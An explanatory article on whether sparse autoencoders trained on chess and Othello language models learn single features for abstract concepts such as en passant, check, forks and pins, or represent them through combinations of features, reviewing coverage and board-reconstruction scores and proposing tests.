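# Are high-level concepts represented by single sparse autoencoder features or by combinations of features?

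## What does it mean for a concept to have its own feature?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger one to break that activity into parts a person can name. Each part, called a *feature*, is a learned unit that is active for some inputs and inactive for most. Researchers have found features for the Golden Gate Bridge, for words that begin with "w" and, in a model that plays chess, for a knight on one particular square. Abstract properties are harder. The chess model might have one feature that is active exactly when a rare kind of pawn capture is legal, or it might only have features for the simpler facts that make the capture legal, so that an observer would have to read several of them at once. The difference affects what people can learn about a model from an SAE. It also matters for the common practice of grading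 an SAE by its single best feature for each property on a list.

A *concept* is a property that people define, such as "the king is in check". A *dictionary* is the full set of features of one SAE. Papers differ in how they use "concept" and "feature". *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026), for example, uses "feature" for a concept that the model itself works with, and calls the learned unit a "latent".

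### Activations, directions and superposition

A language model processes text in layers. After each layer, it holds a list of numbers for each piece of text, called an *activation vector*. *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (Karvonen, Wright and colleagues, 2024) studied a small chess model with eight layers and 512 numbers per vector, trained on 16 million human games from the website Lichess. The model receives a game as text ("1. e4 e5 2. Nf3") and predicts what comes next. It is given only the moves, never the board, yet 99.8 per cent of its predicted moves are legal. This would be hard to explain if its activation vectors did not represent the position in some form.

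Researchers usually assume the *linear representation hypothesis*, which is that a concept corresponds to a direction in the space of activation vectors. The more strongly the concept is present, the further the vector extends in that direction, and when several concepts are present, their contributions add up. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) illustrates this with a picture of a mountain, whose vector extends far along the directions for "tallness", "symmetry", "pyramid", "peak" and potentially "Matterhorn". A model could also represent the Matterhorn using only the more general directions, without having a separate one for it.

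*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby et al., 2026) separates a strong form of the hypothesis, that models represent everything as directions, from a weak form, that they represent some things that way. The strong form has counterexamples, such as the circle in which some language models arrange the days of the week. No counterexample can refute the weak form, because it doesn't specify which things are represented as directions. Lee and colleagues therefore want every claim to specify its model, layer, concept and test data. This is a good rule for SAE features too, because "abstract concepts get their own features" is too vague to be true or false until someone specifies which concepts and which model.

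A space of 512 dimensions can hold at most 512 mutually perpendicular directions, and a model may need to represent many more concepts than that. *Superposition* means storing more concepts than there are dimensions, in directions that are only nearly perpendicular. The number of such directions can grow exponentially with the dimension, but the concepts interfere with one another, so one active concept looks like a faint activation of others. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) shows this trade-off in a tiny network with two dimensions and five artificial properties to store. The network stored only the two most important properties when the properties were present most of the time, but stored all five, arranged as a pentagon, when each was absent 90 per cent of the time. Rare properties seldom occur together, so interference between them causes little error.

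Superposition also explains why individual neurons are hard to interpret. A neuron is one of the numbers in a layer, and the model's directions need not line up with single neurons. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the example of a neuron that responds to city names, date formats, programming-language tokens and proper names.

### What a sparse autoencoder does

An SAE is an attempt to undo this packing. It rebuilds each activation vector **x** as a sum of a few directions out of a large stock:

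$$\mathbf{x} \approx \mathbf{b} + \sum_{i=1}^{m} f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_i$$

The vector **d**ᵢ is the direction of feature *i*, which stays fixed after training. The non-negative number *f*ᵢ(**x**) is that feature's activation on this input, and **b** is a constant vector. The dictionary size *m* is larger than the number of entries in **x**. For the chess model's 512-entry vectors, Karvonen and colleagues trained dictionaries of 4,096 and 8,192 features.

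The *encoder* computes the activations. In the standard design, it takes a weighted sum of the numbers in **x** for each feature, adds a constant, and replaces any negative result with zero. The *decoder* then computes the sum in the formula. Training reduces both the reconstruction error and a penalty on the total size of the activations (the L1 penalty), which drives most of them to zero. The penalty also shrinks the remaining activations, because it links the choice of which features are on to how strongly they are on. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) treats the later designs largely as ways to loosen that link or to control sparsity more directly. For example, TopK SAEs drop the penalty and keep only the *k* largest activations on each input.

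A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is trained to reconstruct its input accurately using few active units. The training objective doesn't refer to concepts, but researchers hope the resulting units will be ones that people can name. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) describes the ideal, in which each feature stands for one concept and each concept has one feature. It also points out that someone has to decide before training how many concepts the layer contains at the right level of detail, a number nobody knows for a real model. If the SAE has fewer features than that, it leaves out or merges concepts. If it has more, it ends up with duplicates or with features that never activate.

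### The chess

Chess is useful because a short program can decide whether a concept applies. The board's eight columns, called files, are lettered a to h, and its eight rows, called ranks, are numbered 1 to 8 from White's side. The square f3 is where the f-file meets the third rank.

A king is in *check* when an enemy piece attacks it, and the player must deal with the attack at once. A *fork* is a simultaneous attack by one piece on two or more enemy pieces. A *pin* holds a piece in place because a more valuable piece stands behind it on the line of attack. Karvonen and colleagues count only forks of the opponent's major pieces and pins with the king behind the pinned piece.

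*En passant* is a special pawn capture in chess. A pawn normally advances one square, may advance two on its first move, and captures diagonally. Under the laws of the international chess federation, FIDE (2022), if a pawn advances two squares and lands beside an enemy pawn, that pawn may capture it as though it had advanced only one. For example, if White has a pawn on e5 and Black moves a pawn from d7 to d5, White may move the e5 pawn to d6 and take the black pawn off the board. White loses this right by playing any other move first. The concept "an en passant capture is available" therefore combines three conditions: the opponent's last move was a two-square pawn advance, one of the player's own pawns is beside that pawn on the same rank, and the capture does not expose the player's own king to check. The first condition depends on the previous move, so the current position of the pieces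 is not enough to determine whether the capture is available.

In chess, people call "a knight on f3" a *low-level* concept and "an en passant capture is available" a *high-level* one. Karvonen and colleagues list the two sorts separately. The low-level list pairs each of the twelve kinds of piece with each of the 64 squares, which makes 768 concepts. They chose the high-level list from their knowledge of the game and from earlier work on the chess program AlphaZero. Both lists consist of *board state properties*, which are rules that assign 0 or 1 to a position. The high-level list includes forks, which require an accurate picture of the board, but also "the player to move still has a queen", which an observer could work out from the list of moves.

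The model's concepts may well differ from the ones people use. Karvonen and colleagues found one feature that responds to a knight on e2 or on e7. People would describe this as a combination of two squares, but from the side of the player to move it may be a single concept, an enemy knight on the e-file one row in front of the enemy's back row. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) defines a concept as a set of inputs. Under this definition, every feature picks out a concept, and a feature looks muddled only relative to the sets that people have words for.

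Elhage and colleagues could not find a definition of a feature that satisfied them. Counting any function of the input as a feature was too broad, since "cat plus car" would qualify, and counting only properties that humans understand was too narrow. They settled on defining a feature as a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron, and admitted that this is slightly circular.

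### Probes and scores

A *linear probe* is a classifier trained on labelled examples to detect one concept in the activations. Researchers run the model over many positions, use a program to label each one (fork or no fork), and fit a set of weights so that the weighted sum of the activation numbers lies above a threshold when the concept is present. A feature in a standard SAE has the same form, a weighted sum and a cut-off, but the SAE learns it without labels. A successful probe shows that the activations contain the information in linear form, but not that the model uses it. Lee and colleagues count confusing these two claims among the main faults of the literature.

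Researchers compare a feature with a concept by treating the feature as a detector that is "on" when its activation exceeds some threshold. Suppose that en passant is available in 20 of 1,000 chess positions, and that a feature is on in 16 positions, 12 of them among the 20. Its *precision*, the share of its detections that are correct, is 12/16 = 0.75. Its *recall*, the share of real cases that it detects, is 12/20 = 0.60. The *F1 score* combines them as 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall) = 0.67. Accuracy is not useful for so rare a concept, because a detector that is never on is right 98 per cent of the time, even though its F1 is 0. Karvonen and colleagues define coverage as the F1 of the best single feature for each concept, averaged over a list of concepts.

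### Six possible answers

When somebody asks whether a concept has its own feature, the true answer could be any of the following.

1. One feature matches the concept. A feature is on when the player to move is in check, and at no other time.
2. Several specialised features cover it between them (OR). One feature responds to en passant captures that land on d6, another to those that land on e6, and so on across the board.
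3. Several simpler features must be active together (AND). En passant is available when the features for "the opponent has just advanced a pawn two squares" and "one of my pawns stands beside it" are both on.
4. A weighted sum of features expresses it. An open line to the enemy king, an active queen and a nearby knight each add some evidence that a checking move exists.
5. The model represents it linearly but the SAE misses it. A probe detects pins in the activations, and no reading of the features recovers them.
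6. The model does not represent it linearly. No weighted sum of the activations tells forks from other positions.

A low score for the best single feature is consistent with both the OR and AND cases. Suppose four specialised features each fire on a different five of the 20 en passant positions, with no false alarms. Each has an F1 of 0.40, but combining them with OR identifies all 20 positions without error. A broad feature for "one of my pawns has reached the fifth rank" might fire on 200 positions, including all 20 en passant positions. Its precision would be 0.10 and its F1 only 0.18, though it could be one half of an exact AND. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) gives a similar example from vision models, in which "yellow head", "yellow crown" and "yellow throat" may share a feature for yellow and differ in the features that accompany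 it. A matching method that allows one feature per concept cannot capture this combination.

Zhang and colleagues work out when a single feature could represent a concept. A standard feature is active everywhere on one side of a flat boundary in activation space, so it can match a concept exactly only if one such boundary separates all the concept's examples from everything else. Several features joined by AND pick out a region with several flat boundaries, so they only require that no other examples lie inside the convex hull of the concept's examples, the smallest region without dents that contains them all. A cluster surrounded by other clusters can't be matched by a single feature but may be matched by a combination. Combining features also gives many more possible detectors, since a dictionary of 4,096 features contains about 8.4 million pairs. These theorems assume that the encoder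 weights can be chosen freely, so they don't establish which features training finds.

If we apply the weights **w** of a successful linear probe to the SAE's formula, the probe's sum becomes a constant, plus each activation *f*ᵢ times the fixed number **w**·**d**ᵢ, plus **w** applied to the SAE's reconstruction error. So if the reconstruction were perfect, every concept that a linear probe can read would also be a weighted sum of features. The SAE loses such a concept only to the extent that the concept lies in the reconstruction error. But the sum may include thousands of features, and few people would then say that the dictionary contains the concept, so what matters is how few features are enough.

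Real scores are often consistent with several of the six possibilities. For "the player to move could give check", Karvonen and colleagues report an F1 of 0.93 for a linear probe and 0.54 for the best single feature. The information is present in nearly linear form, but no single feature captures it. We can't tell from these two scores whether several features represent it together or the SAE has lost part of it.

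A probe's failure is ambiguous as well. The probe for forks reaches only 0.68, which Karvonen and colleagues say suggests that the model does not represent forks linearly. They add that further experiments would be needed to learn whether it represents them at all. A probe can also fail because the concept is defined in different terms from the model's. In Othello, a game played with discs that are black on one side and white on the other, Lee and colleagues recount that linear probes for "black" against "white" were right only 62 to 75 per cent of the time, while probes for "mine" against "yours" reached 99 per cent on the same model. The model did represent the board linearly, but in terms of "mine" and "yours". A disc is black if it is mine and Black is to move, or yours and White is to move, and no weighted sum of "mine" and "Black to move" can express that rule.

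## What did the chess and Othello experiments find?

A low score for the best single feature can mean that several features represent the concept together or that the SAE failed to capture it. Karvonen and colleagues therefore scored each SAE in two ways. Coverage measures how well the best single feature matches each concept. Board reconstruction measures how much of a position can be recovered from many features together. For the positions of chess pieces, the two scores differ widely for the same SAE.

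### Two models and a thousand SAEs

The experiments used two language models with the same architecture, one for chess and one for Othello. In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on an 8-by-8 board, and a player who traps a line of enemy discs between two of their own flips them to their own colour. The Othello model learned from 20 million games in which a program chose legal moves at random. Such games contain no strategy, so Karvonen and colleagues defined high-level concepts only for chess. For Othello, they used 128 concepts, one for each player having a disc on each of the 64 squares.

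They trained SAEs on the activation vectors after the sixth of each model's eight layers, where linear probes had already read many properties of the board accurately. This running vector, which each layer reads and adds to, is called the *residual stream*. For each game they trained more than 500 SAEs, varying the dictionary size, the strength of the sparsity penalty and the training method. They did this partly to test a new method called *p-annealing*, which replaces the L1 penalty with the sum of the activations, each raised to the power *p*. Training starts at *p* = 1, which is the ordinary L1 penalty, and lowers *p* to 0.2. As *p* falls, the penalty gets closer to a count of active features, so a strong activation is penalized little more than a weak one.

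Some measurement choices affect the scores. The chess model reads one character at a time, and halfway through a move, such as at the "f" in "Nf3", there is no definite board position to compare with. Karvonen and colleagues therefore measured only at the full stop after each move number, when White is about to move. This also meant that "my king" and "the white king" were always the same piece, which matters because the interpretable features mostly track properties relative to the player to move.

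The chess experiments also excluded pieces still on their starting squares. Most pieces are on those squares early in a game, so a detector that tracks only how far into the text it is can predict most of the board. An SAE on the first layer, where probes find very little about the board, scored 0.52 on reconstruction with those pieces included and 0.01 without them.

### How coverage works

Karvonen and colleagues set the threshold above which feature *i* counts as on at a fraction *t* of the largest activation that the feature ever reaches:

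$$\phi_{i,t}(\mathbf{x}) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } f_i(\mathbf{x}) > t \cdot f_i^{\max} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Adam Karvonen, the paper's first author, writes in the blog post *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders with Board Game Models* that the team recorded each feature's maximum activation over 256,000 tokens (a token is one unit of the model's input) and tried ten thresholds, from 0 to 90 per cent of that maximum.

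For a list *G* of concepts, coverage is then

$$\mathrm{Cov} = \frac{1}{|G|} \sum_{g \in G} \max_{t}\, \max_{i}\, F_1(\phi_{i,t};\, g)$$

For each concept *g*, this means computing the F1 score of every feature at every threshold and keeping the highest. With 8,192 features and ten thresholds, there are 81,920 possible detectors for each concept. Coverage reaches 1 only if every concept on the list has a feature that detects it without error. The highest scores vary widely even among simple concepts. In a worked example on their conference slides, Karvonen and colleagues give 0.99 for a white pawn on b6, 0.83 for a white pawn on b7, and 0.23 for a black queen on h7.

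The printed formula picks the best threshold separately for each concept, but the text beside it describes one threshold for all concepts, usually 0, 0.1 or 0.2. Cao, Hindupur and Ba used the same evaluation code on the Othello model in *From States to Dynamics* (2026) and wrote the formula with a single shared threshold. A shared threshold can't give a higher score than separate thresholds.

### How board reconstruction works

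Reconstruction does not require a single feature to activate for every case of a concept, only that the concept be present when the feature is active.

1. On a set of training games, find every concept for which a feature is at least 95 per cent precise, and label the feature with those concepts. A feature may receive several labels or none.
2. On games not used in the first step, look at which features are on in each position, and predict every concept that any of them is labelled with.
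3. Compare the predicted board with the real one by F1, and average over positions.

In symbols, the prediction for concept *g* is

$$P_g(\mathbf{x}) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } \phi_{i,t}(\mathbf{x}) = 1 \text{ for any feature } i \text{ labelled with } g \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

and the score over the test positions is

$$\mathrm{Rec} = \frac{1}{|D_{\text{test}}|} \sum_{\mathbf{x} \in D_{\text{test}}} \max_{t}\, F_1\big(P(\mathbf{x});\, \mathbf{b}\big)$$

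where **b** is the true board for that position.

*Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders with Board Game Models* describes how one chess feature, number 172, is labelled. A white knight is on f3 in 98 per cent of the positions where the feature is active, and in all of those where it exceeds 20 per cent of its maximum. A black bishop is on g4 in 79 per cent of the positions where the feature is active, and in 98 per cent of those where it exceeds half its maximum. The feature therefore gets two labels at the half-maximum threshold. It gets none for black pawns, which are spread over many squares when it is active. The knight and bishop placements are related, because Black often moves a bishop to g4 to attack a knight on f3, and one reader of the post wondered whether the feature marks a particular opening.

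The prediction rule combines features only by OR. If two features are each imprecise but reliably indicate a concept when both are on, neither gets a label and the pair contributes nothing. Karvonen and colleagues warn that other ways of recovering the board from features may give qualitatively different results. A high reconstruction score is therefore good evidence that a group of specialised features covers a concept, but a low score provides little evidence about combinations by AND.

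### Pieces on squares

Karvonen and colleagues compared the SAEs with linear probes and with a control. For the control, they took the same network with random weights in place of the trained ones and trained SAEs on that. A random network has learned nothing about chess, but its activations still depend on the text it receives, so the control shows how far cues in the text alone can carry a score. These are the best results for the low-level concepts:

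| Score | Linear probe | SAE on trained model | SAE on random network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess, coverage | 0.98 | 0.48 | 0.11 |
| Chess, reconstruction | 0.98 | 0.85 | 0.01 |
| Othello, coverage | 0.99 | 0.52 | 0.27 |
| Othello, reconstruction | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.08 |

Reconstruction shows that the chess SAE captures most of what the probes can read, although coverage alone suggests that it misses half. Karvonen and colleagues attribute this to the many features that precisely detect a configuration, such as "white pawn on e4, white knight on f3". Such a feature is active in only some of the positions with a knight on f3, so its recall for the knight is poor, which lowers its F1. Other features can detect the same knight in other configurations, so a group of features finds cases that any one of them misses. The group works as an OR, and each feature in it belongs to several concepts at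 once. If the combined predictions are about 95 per cent precise, a reconstruction score of 0.85 means that the labelled features together find roughly three quarters of the pieces that count towards the score.

The team had expected something like this. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders with Board Game Models* attributes the 95 per cent precision rule partly to studies of chess experts, who remember realistic arrangements of pieces very well and random ones badly. That suggests people store a position as familiar patterns, and a model might do the same. If it does, a correct dictionary would contain features for those patterns rather than one for every piece and square. The team therefore doubts that 1.0 is the right target for coverage. An SAE that faithfully reproduced the model's representations might have a coverage "significantly below 1.0", and nobody knows what the maximum should be.

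Reconstruction scores are still lower than the probes' scores, by 0.13 in chess and 0.04 in Othello. Karvonen and colleagues take this as a sign that the SAEs don't capture everything in the activations, but the prediction rule could also explain some of the gap, since it uses only precise features and combines them only with OR. Dictionaries of 8,192 features scored higher than those of 4,096 on both coverage and reconstruction, though the two sizes looked equally good on the older, usual measures, which are the number of active features and how well the model predicts moves when the SAE's reconstruction replaces its activations.

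An appendix table in the paper gives the best chess SAE 0.41 on coverage and 0.67 on reconstruction for piece positions, but the paper reports 0.48 and 0.85 elsewhere. The scores for the linear probe (0.98) and the control (0.11 and 0.01) are the same in both places, so the difference must come from the SAEs for the trained model or from how the team scored them. The paper doesn't explain it. Karvonen and colleagues revised the paper between July and October 2024, and one of the tables may use an earlier or smaller set of SAEs, but this is a guess. Reconstruction is well above coverage in both pairs of figures. The discrepancy matters more for the high-level concepts, because their individual scores appear only in the appendix table and may understate what the best SAEs achieved.

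### High-level concepts in chess

The strategic list has fourteen entries. Twelve are single concepts, and the other two are sets of 64 concepts, one for each square of the board. In one set, the concept is that the opponent threatens the square, and in the other, that the player can legally move there. Three entries concern *castling*, a joint move of king and rook that a player may make only if neither piece has moved before. "Ambiguous move" means two pieces of the same kind can reach the same square, so the written move needs an extra letter or number to tell them apart.

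The table shows Karvonen and colleagues' scores for the trained model, then for the random network. Each SAE score is the best from any of their SAEs, so two scores in the same row may come from different SAEs.

| Concept | Probe | Reconstruction | Coverage | Random: probe | Random: reconstruction | Random: coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Player is in check | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.13 |
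| En passant available | 0.96 | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.06 |
| Player could give check | 0.93 | 0.27 | 0.54 | 0.19 | 0.03 | 0.52 |
| Ambiguous move exists | 0.72 | 0.25 | 0.57 | 0.13 | 0.00 | 0.52 |
| Player can capture the queen | 0.66 | 0.62 | 0.48 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.09 |
| Fork | 0.68 | 0.13 | 0.38 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.07 |
| Pin | 0.67 | 0.20 | 0.33 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.25 |
| Player has a queen | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.85 | 0.95 | 0.93 |
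| Player has both bishops | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.81 |
| Player may still castle | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.75 | 0.65 |
| ... on the king's side | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.81 | 0.89 | 0.75 | 0.65 |
| ... on the queen's side | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.89 | 0.75 | 0.64 |
| Threatened squares | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.71 | 0.82 | 0.73 | 0.60 |
| Legal destination squares | 0.92 | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.65 | 0.36 | 0.45 |
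| Piece positions | 0.98 | 0.67 | 0.41 | 0.26 | 0.01 | 0.11 |

En passant is the strongest example of a high-level concept with its own feature. The feature's F1 of 0.90 requires a recall of at least 0.82, even with no false positives. White's en passant captures can land on any of eight squares, a6 to h6, so a feature tied to one landing square could reach that recall only if at least 82% of the captures in the data happened there. The labelled group of features scores 0.92, so the others add little to the single feature. Chance is an unlikely explanation, even for a rare concept and 81,920 candidate detectors, because the same search on the random network produced a best score of only 0.06.

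Being in check has a perfect score in all three columns and a low control score. However, players write a plus sign after a move that gives check, so the model can tell from the text that a player is in check, without working it out from the board.

For several other concepts, the best feature from the untrained control network scores nearly as high as the best feature from the trained network. For "the player has a queen", the scores are 0.93 and 0.96. Queens tend to leave the board as a game goes on, so a feature that tracks the move number will score well. Karvonen and colleagues attribute such scores to move number and to patterns in the notation, such as "O-O" for castling.

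For "the player could give check", the trained model's coverage is 0.54 and the random one's is 0.52, probably because common concepts can score well on coverage even without a dedicated feature. A detector that is always on has a recall of 1 and a precision equal to the share *p* of positions where the concept holds, so its F1 is 2*p*/(1 + *p*). If a check were available in 35 per cent of positions, this detector would score 0.52. The paper doesn't report how often each concept occurs, so the explanation is unconfirmed, but it fits the control's reconstruction score of 0.03, since an always-on detector fails the test for precision. Ambiguous moves have the same control coverage, 0.52, and the trained model's 0.57 is barely better. For rare concepts such as en passant, an always-on detector would score close to zero. These figures give no evidence of a dedicated feature for checking moves,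 although the probe scores 0.93 on the concept.

For the concept "the player can capture the queen", no single feature scores above 0.48, but the labelled features together reach 0.62 on reconstruction, close to the probe's 0.66, while the control scores zero. We would expect this pattern if specialised features each covered part of the concept. For example, Karvonen and colleagues illustrate a feature that detects a rook's threat to a queen anywhere on the board. A set of such features, one for each kind of attacker, would produce scores like these, but it is not known whether the dictionary contains the rest of the set.

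The same illustration includes a feature for pins, despite their low scores. It activates, with a precision above 95 per cent, on moves that block a diagonal check with a piece that is then pinned, whatever the squares or the piece. This concept is abstract, and more specific than the pin concept on the researchers' list. But the reconstruction score of 0.20 implies that the labelled features, even if they are this precise, together detect only about one pin in nine. The other pins may be represented by features that no single label fits, or may be missing from the dictionary. Since the probe itself scores only 0.67, they may not be represented linearly in the activations at all.

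### Single squares and combinations in Othello

The Othello coverage scores need correcting before they can be compared with the chess scores. Cao and colleagues found that the evaluation code skips empty squares when it looks for features but still counts them in the average. It divides the total score of 128 concepts by 192, so no Othello dictionary can have a coverage above 0.667. They reported the uncorrected values so that their results could be compared with those in the 2024 paper.

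If the published 0.52 comes from the same division, the average over the 128 concepts that count is 0.78. The random network's 0.27 becomes about 0.41, which is roughly what an always-on feature would earn, because over a whole game a given square holds a given player's disc about a quarter of the time. An Othello square is therefore much more likely to have a good feature of its own than the published number suggests. (The linear probe's 0.99 is above the ceiling, so its score must come from a different calculation.)

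Earlier attempts on Othello had worse results. In a 2024 report that Cao and colleagues cite, an SAE with 1,024 features had good detectors for only 9 of 180 square states that linear probes could read. All nine detected whether a square was empty, which is easy because a square stays occupied once somebody plays there. Using separate weights for the encoder and decoder and moving to an earlier layer raised the count to 33, the figure that *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders with Board Game Models* quotes. The experiment used a new copy of the Othello model that had much less training than the original, and about 5 per cent of its predicted moves were illegal, so the model may explain some of the shortfall. But another group reported very similar results with the original model.

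These counts conflict with the later coverage scores less than they seem to. They come from dictionaries a quarter or an eighth of the size, and they include only features that pass a fixed standard, whereas coverage also includes partial matches. They also include only features that match the state of a single square. The SAE with nine successes had other features that were easy to interpret but matched no single square, including one that was strongly active when all five squares from f2 to f6 held white discs.

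What features represent also depends on the layer. A researcher who trained SAEs on several layers of the original model found features for single squares more often in the middle layers, while features in later layers tended to represent a few neighbouring squares in a particular arrangement. A plausible reason is that the last layers have to produce a list of legal moves. Whether a move is legal depends on a line of discs, and once the model has computed that, the state of each separate square is less useful.

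Related evidence comes from the model's own neurons rather than SAE features. Cao and colleagues describe 2025 work by Singh and colleagues, who fitted a decision tree to each neuron, using facts about the board as inputs, and turned each tree into a rule made of ANDs and ORs. Neurons that implement the trapping rule were concentrated in the later layers. Karvonen's team also computed their two scores for raw neurons. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders with Board Game Models* reports that the neurons did surprisingly well, especially in Othello, though the SAEs did better on reconstruction. Single neurons evidently already represent part of what an Othello SAE finds.

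The type of SAE strongly affects the results. Cao and colleagues compared eight designs, each with 8,192 features, on activations from the sixth layer. Five came from SAEs that Karvonen and colleagues had released. They chose versions with similar numbers of active features, between 184 and 260 per position, but reconstruction scores still ranged from 0.464 to 0.938. So a concept that seems missing from one SAE may be readable in another trained on the same model, and a single SAE's score is weak evidence about the model itself.

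Cao and colleagues were mainly interested in a more abstract property, whether a move breaks the rules. They took games made up of random legal moves, replaced one move with an illegal one, and trained a linear probe on the resulting activations. The probe told legal from illegal moves correctly 89 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. They also built a detector that needs no labels. It measures the distance between the activation vectors for consecutive moves, which tends to be unusually short around an illegal move. Given one illegal and one legal move, the detector picked out the illegal one about 68 per cent of the time using the raw activations, and about 75 per cent of the time using the feature activations of the best SAE. The distance in the SAE version depends on all 8,192 features. They did not test whether any single feature detects an illegal move, so there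 is no Othello result yet that corresponds to the en passant result.

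## Do the chess features track the abstract rule or a simpler cue?

Among the high-level chess concepts, check and en passant have the best single features that the random network could not match, with coverage of 1.00 and 0.90. But a feature can score well on a concept by responding to a simpler cue that usually accompanies it. For check, the obvious candidate is the plus sign that players write after a checking move. The en passant feature might just add up separate facts about pawns, and that total would be high in most positions where the capture is available and in some where it isn't.

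### Why separate facts about pawns are not enough

A feature is only a weighted sum with a cut-off, so it could not match en passant exactly if the activation vector held just two kinds of fact about pawns: "my pawn stands on file *x* of the fifth rank" and "their pawn has just advanced two squares on file *y*", with one fact of each kind for every file. The short argument for this is our own and does not come from Karvonen and colleagues.

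A weighted sum has no difficulty with two fixed facts joined by AND. It can give each a weight of 1 and set the threshold at 1.5. En passant is harder because it depends on whether two files are neighbours. Let *u* be the weight for my pawn on a given file and *v* the weight for their advance on a given file, and take four positions in which I have a single pawn on the fifth rank:

| My pawn | Their last move | Capture available? | Weighted sum |
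|---|---|---|---|
| b5 | a7 to a5 | Yes | *u*_b + *v*_a |
| g5 | h7 to h5 | Yes | *u*_g + *v*_h |
| g5 | a7 to a5 | No | *u*_g + *v*_a |
| b5 | h7 to h5 | No | *u*_b + *v*_h |

The two "yes" sums and the two "no" sums have the same total:

$$(u_b + v_a) + (u_g + v_h) = (u_g + v_a) + (u_b + v_h)$$

If some threshold *T* separated the groups, the left side would be greater than 2*T* and the right side would be at most 2*T*. These can't both be true, so no choice of weights works. Other facts about the board that are the same in all four positions don't help, because they add the same amount to every sum.

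A weighted sum does work if the activations contain one fact for each of the fourteen pairs of adjacent files, counting "my pawn on b, theirs on a" separately from "my pawn on a, theirs on b". A feature could add up all fourteen facts with equal weights and be on whenever the total is above zero. (This ignores the rare positions in which the capture would expose the player's own king.) But each fact is already an AND of a pawn and an advance, which the model must have computed in an earlier layer.

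Karvonen's earlier paper on the chess model, *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models* (2024), uses similar reasoning about pieces on squares. A linear probe has little capacity, and the board is not a linear function of the moves in the text, so if the probe can read the board, the model must have computed the non-linear part. The same reasoning applies to en passant, where the linear probe scores 0.96.

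### How good could an approximate cue be?

The proof excludes only an exact match. A weighted sum can still classify three of the four positions correctly, and if the fourth hardly ever occurs in real games, the error will barely lower the sum's score.

The simplest cue of this kind is a detector that is on whenever I have a pawn on the fifth rank and the opponent has just advanced any pawn two squares. The two pawns cannot be on the same file, since mine would block the advance. That leaves 56 combinations of files, of which 14 allow the capture. If all were equally common, the detector would have a precision of 0.25, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.40. For an F1 of 0.90, the pawns would have to be on adjacent files in about 82 per cent of the positions where the detector is on. Weights that favour the most common files could do somewhat better. The combinations are not equally common in real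 games, and Karvonen and colleagues do not report how often each occurs, so we can't calculate what the best additive cue would score on their data.

The feature's recall of at least 0.82 also limits how specialised it can be. Precision and recall are interchangeable in the F1 formula, so its precision must also be at least 0.82, meaning that when it fires, it is right at least 82% of the time. The feature must cover several of the fourteen pairs of files, unless a single pair, such as a white pawn on e5 and a black advance to d5, supplies at least 82% of all cases in the data.

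### The feature in one game

*Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders with Board Game Models* (Karvonen et al.) includes a game in which an en passant feature is active only twice, both times when the player to move could capture en passant. The move list shows that Black has a pawn on b4 from move 19 onwards. White advances a pawn from c2 to c4 on move 23 and another from a2 to a4 on move 24, so Black could capture first on c3 and then on a3. The feature is therefore active for en passant captures between at least two pairs of files, b to c and b to a.

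The game also rules out two very simple cues, since neither a two-square pawn advance nor a black pawn on b4 is enough to activate the feature. The feature stays off when White advances a pawn two squares on moves 1, 4 and 14, before Black has a pawn in place to capture. It also stays off on moves 20 to 22, when the black pawn is already on b4 and White moves other pieces.

The feature may still be adding up the two facts. Both activations involve the same black pawn, and while it stood on b4, White never advanced a pawn two squares on a distant file. If White had moved a pawn from g2 to g4, a feature that follows the rule would have stayed off, but one that adds up separate facts might have been on.

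En passant is possible only after a two-square pawn advance, and no single symbol in the text marks one. In this game, Black plays "c5" twice, first as a two-square advance from c7 on move 1 and then as a one-square advance from c6 on move 20. The two moves are written identically, so the model has to track where the pawn stood before to tell them apart. This makes the en passant score harder to explain by a cue in the notation than the check score.

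### What a direct test would look like

A researcher could construct games that end in the four positions in the table and record the feature's weighted sum before the cut-off. Adding the two "yes" values and subtracting the two "no" values gives zero if the feature only adds up separate facts, and a positive number if it responds to the match between files. Repeating this for many sets of files would also show which of the fourteen pairs the feature covers. We know of no one who has tested the en passant feature this way.

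A forum post, *Fork Around and Find Out Part 2*, applies the same arithmetic to knight forks in Maia 3, a chess model that reads the board directly and imitates human players. The post compares four versions of a position. In the first, a knight move attacks both king and queen. The next two remove the queen or relocate the king, so that the move attacks only one of them. In the last, the move attacks neither. For each version, the post uses the activations at each depth to read the move's *logit*, the model's raw score for an output before it converts scores into probabilities. The fork's logit was close to the sum of the separate contributions from the check and the queen attack. The difference stayed near zero for most of the network and rose to about 1.5 logits at the end.

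The post takes this as evidence that the model assembles forks from parts. The experiment used the smallest Maia 3 model without access to learned features, so a feature for forks could still exist in activations that this method does not read. The result also doesn't extend to en passant, because a fork of king and queen is an AND of two fixed facts, which a sum with a threshold can express. The post is useful here because it shows that the test is practical.

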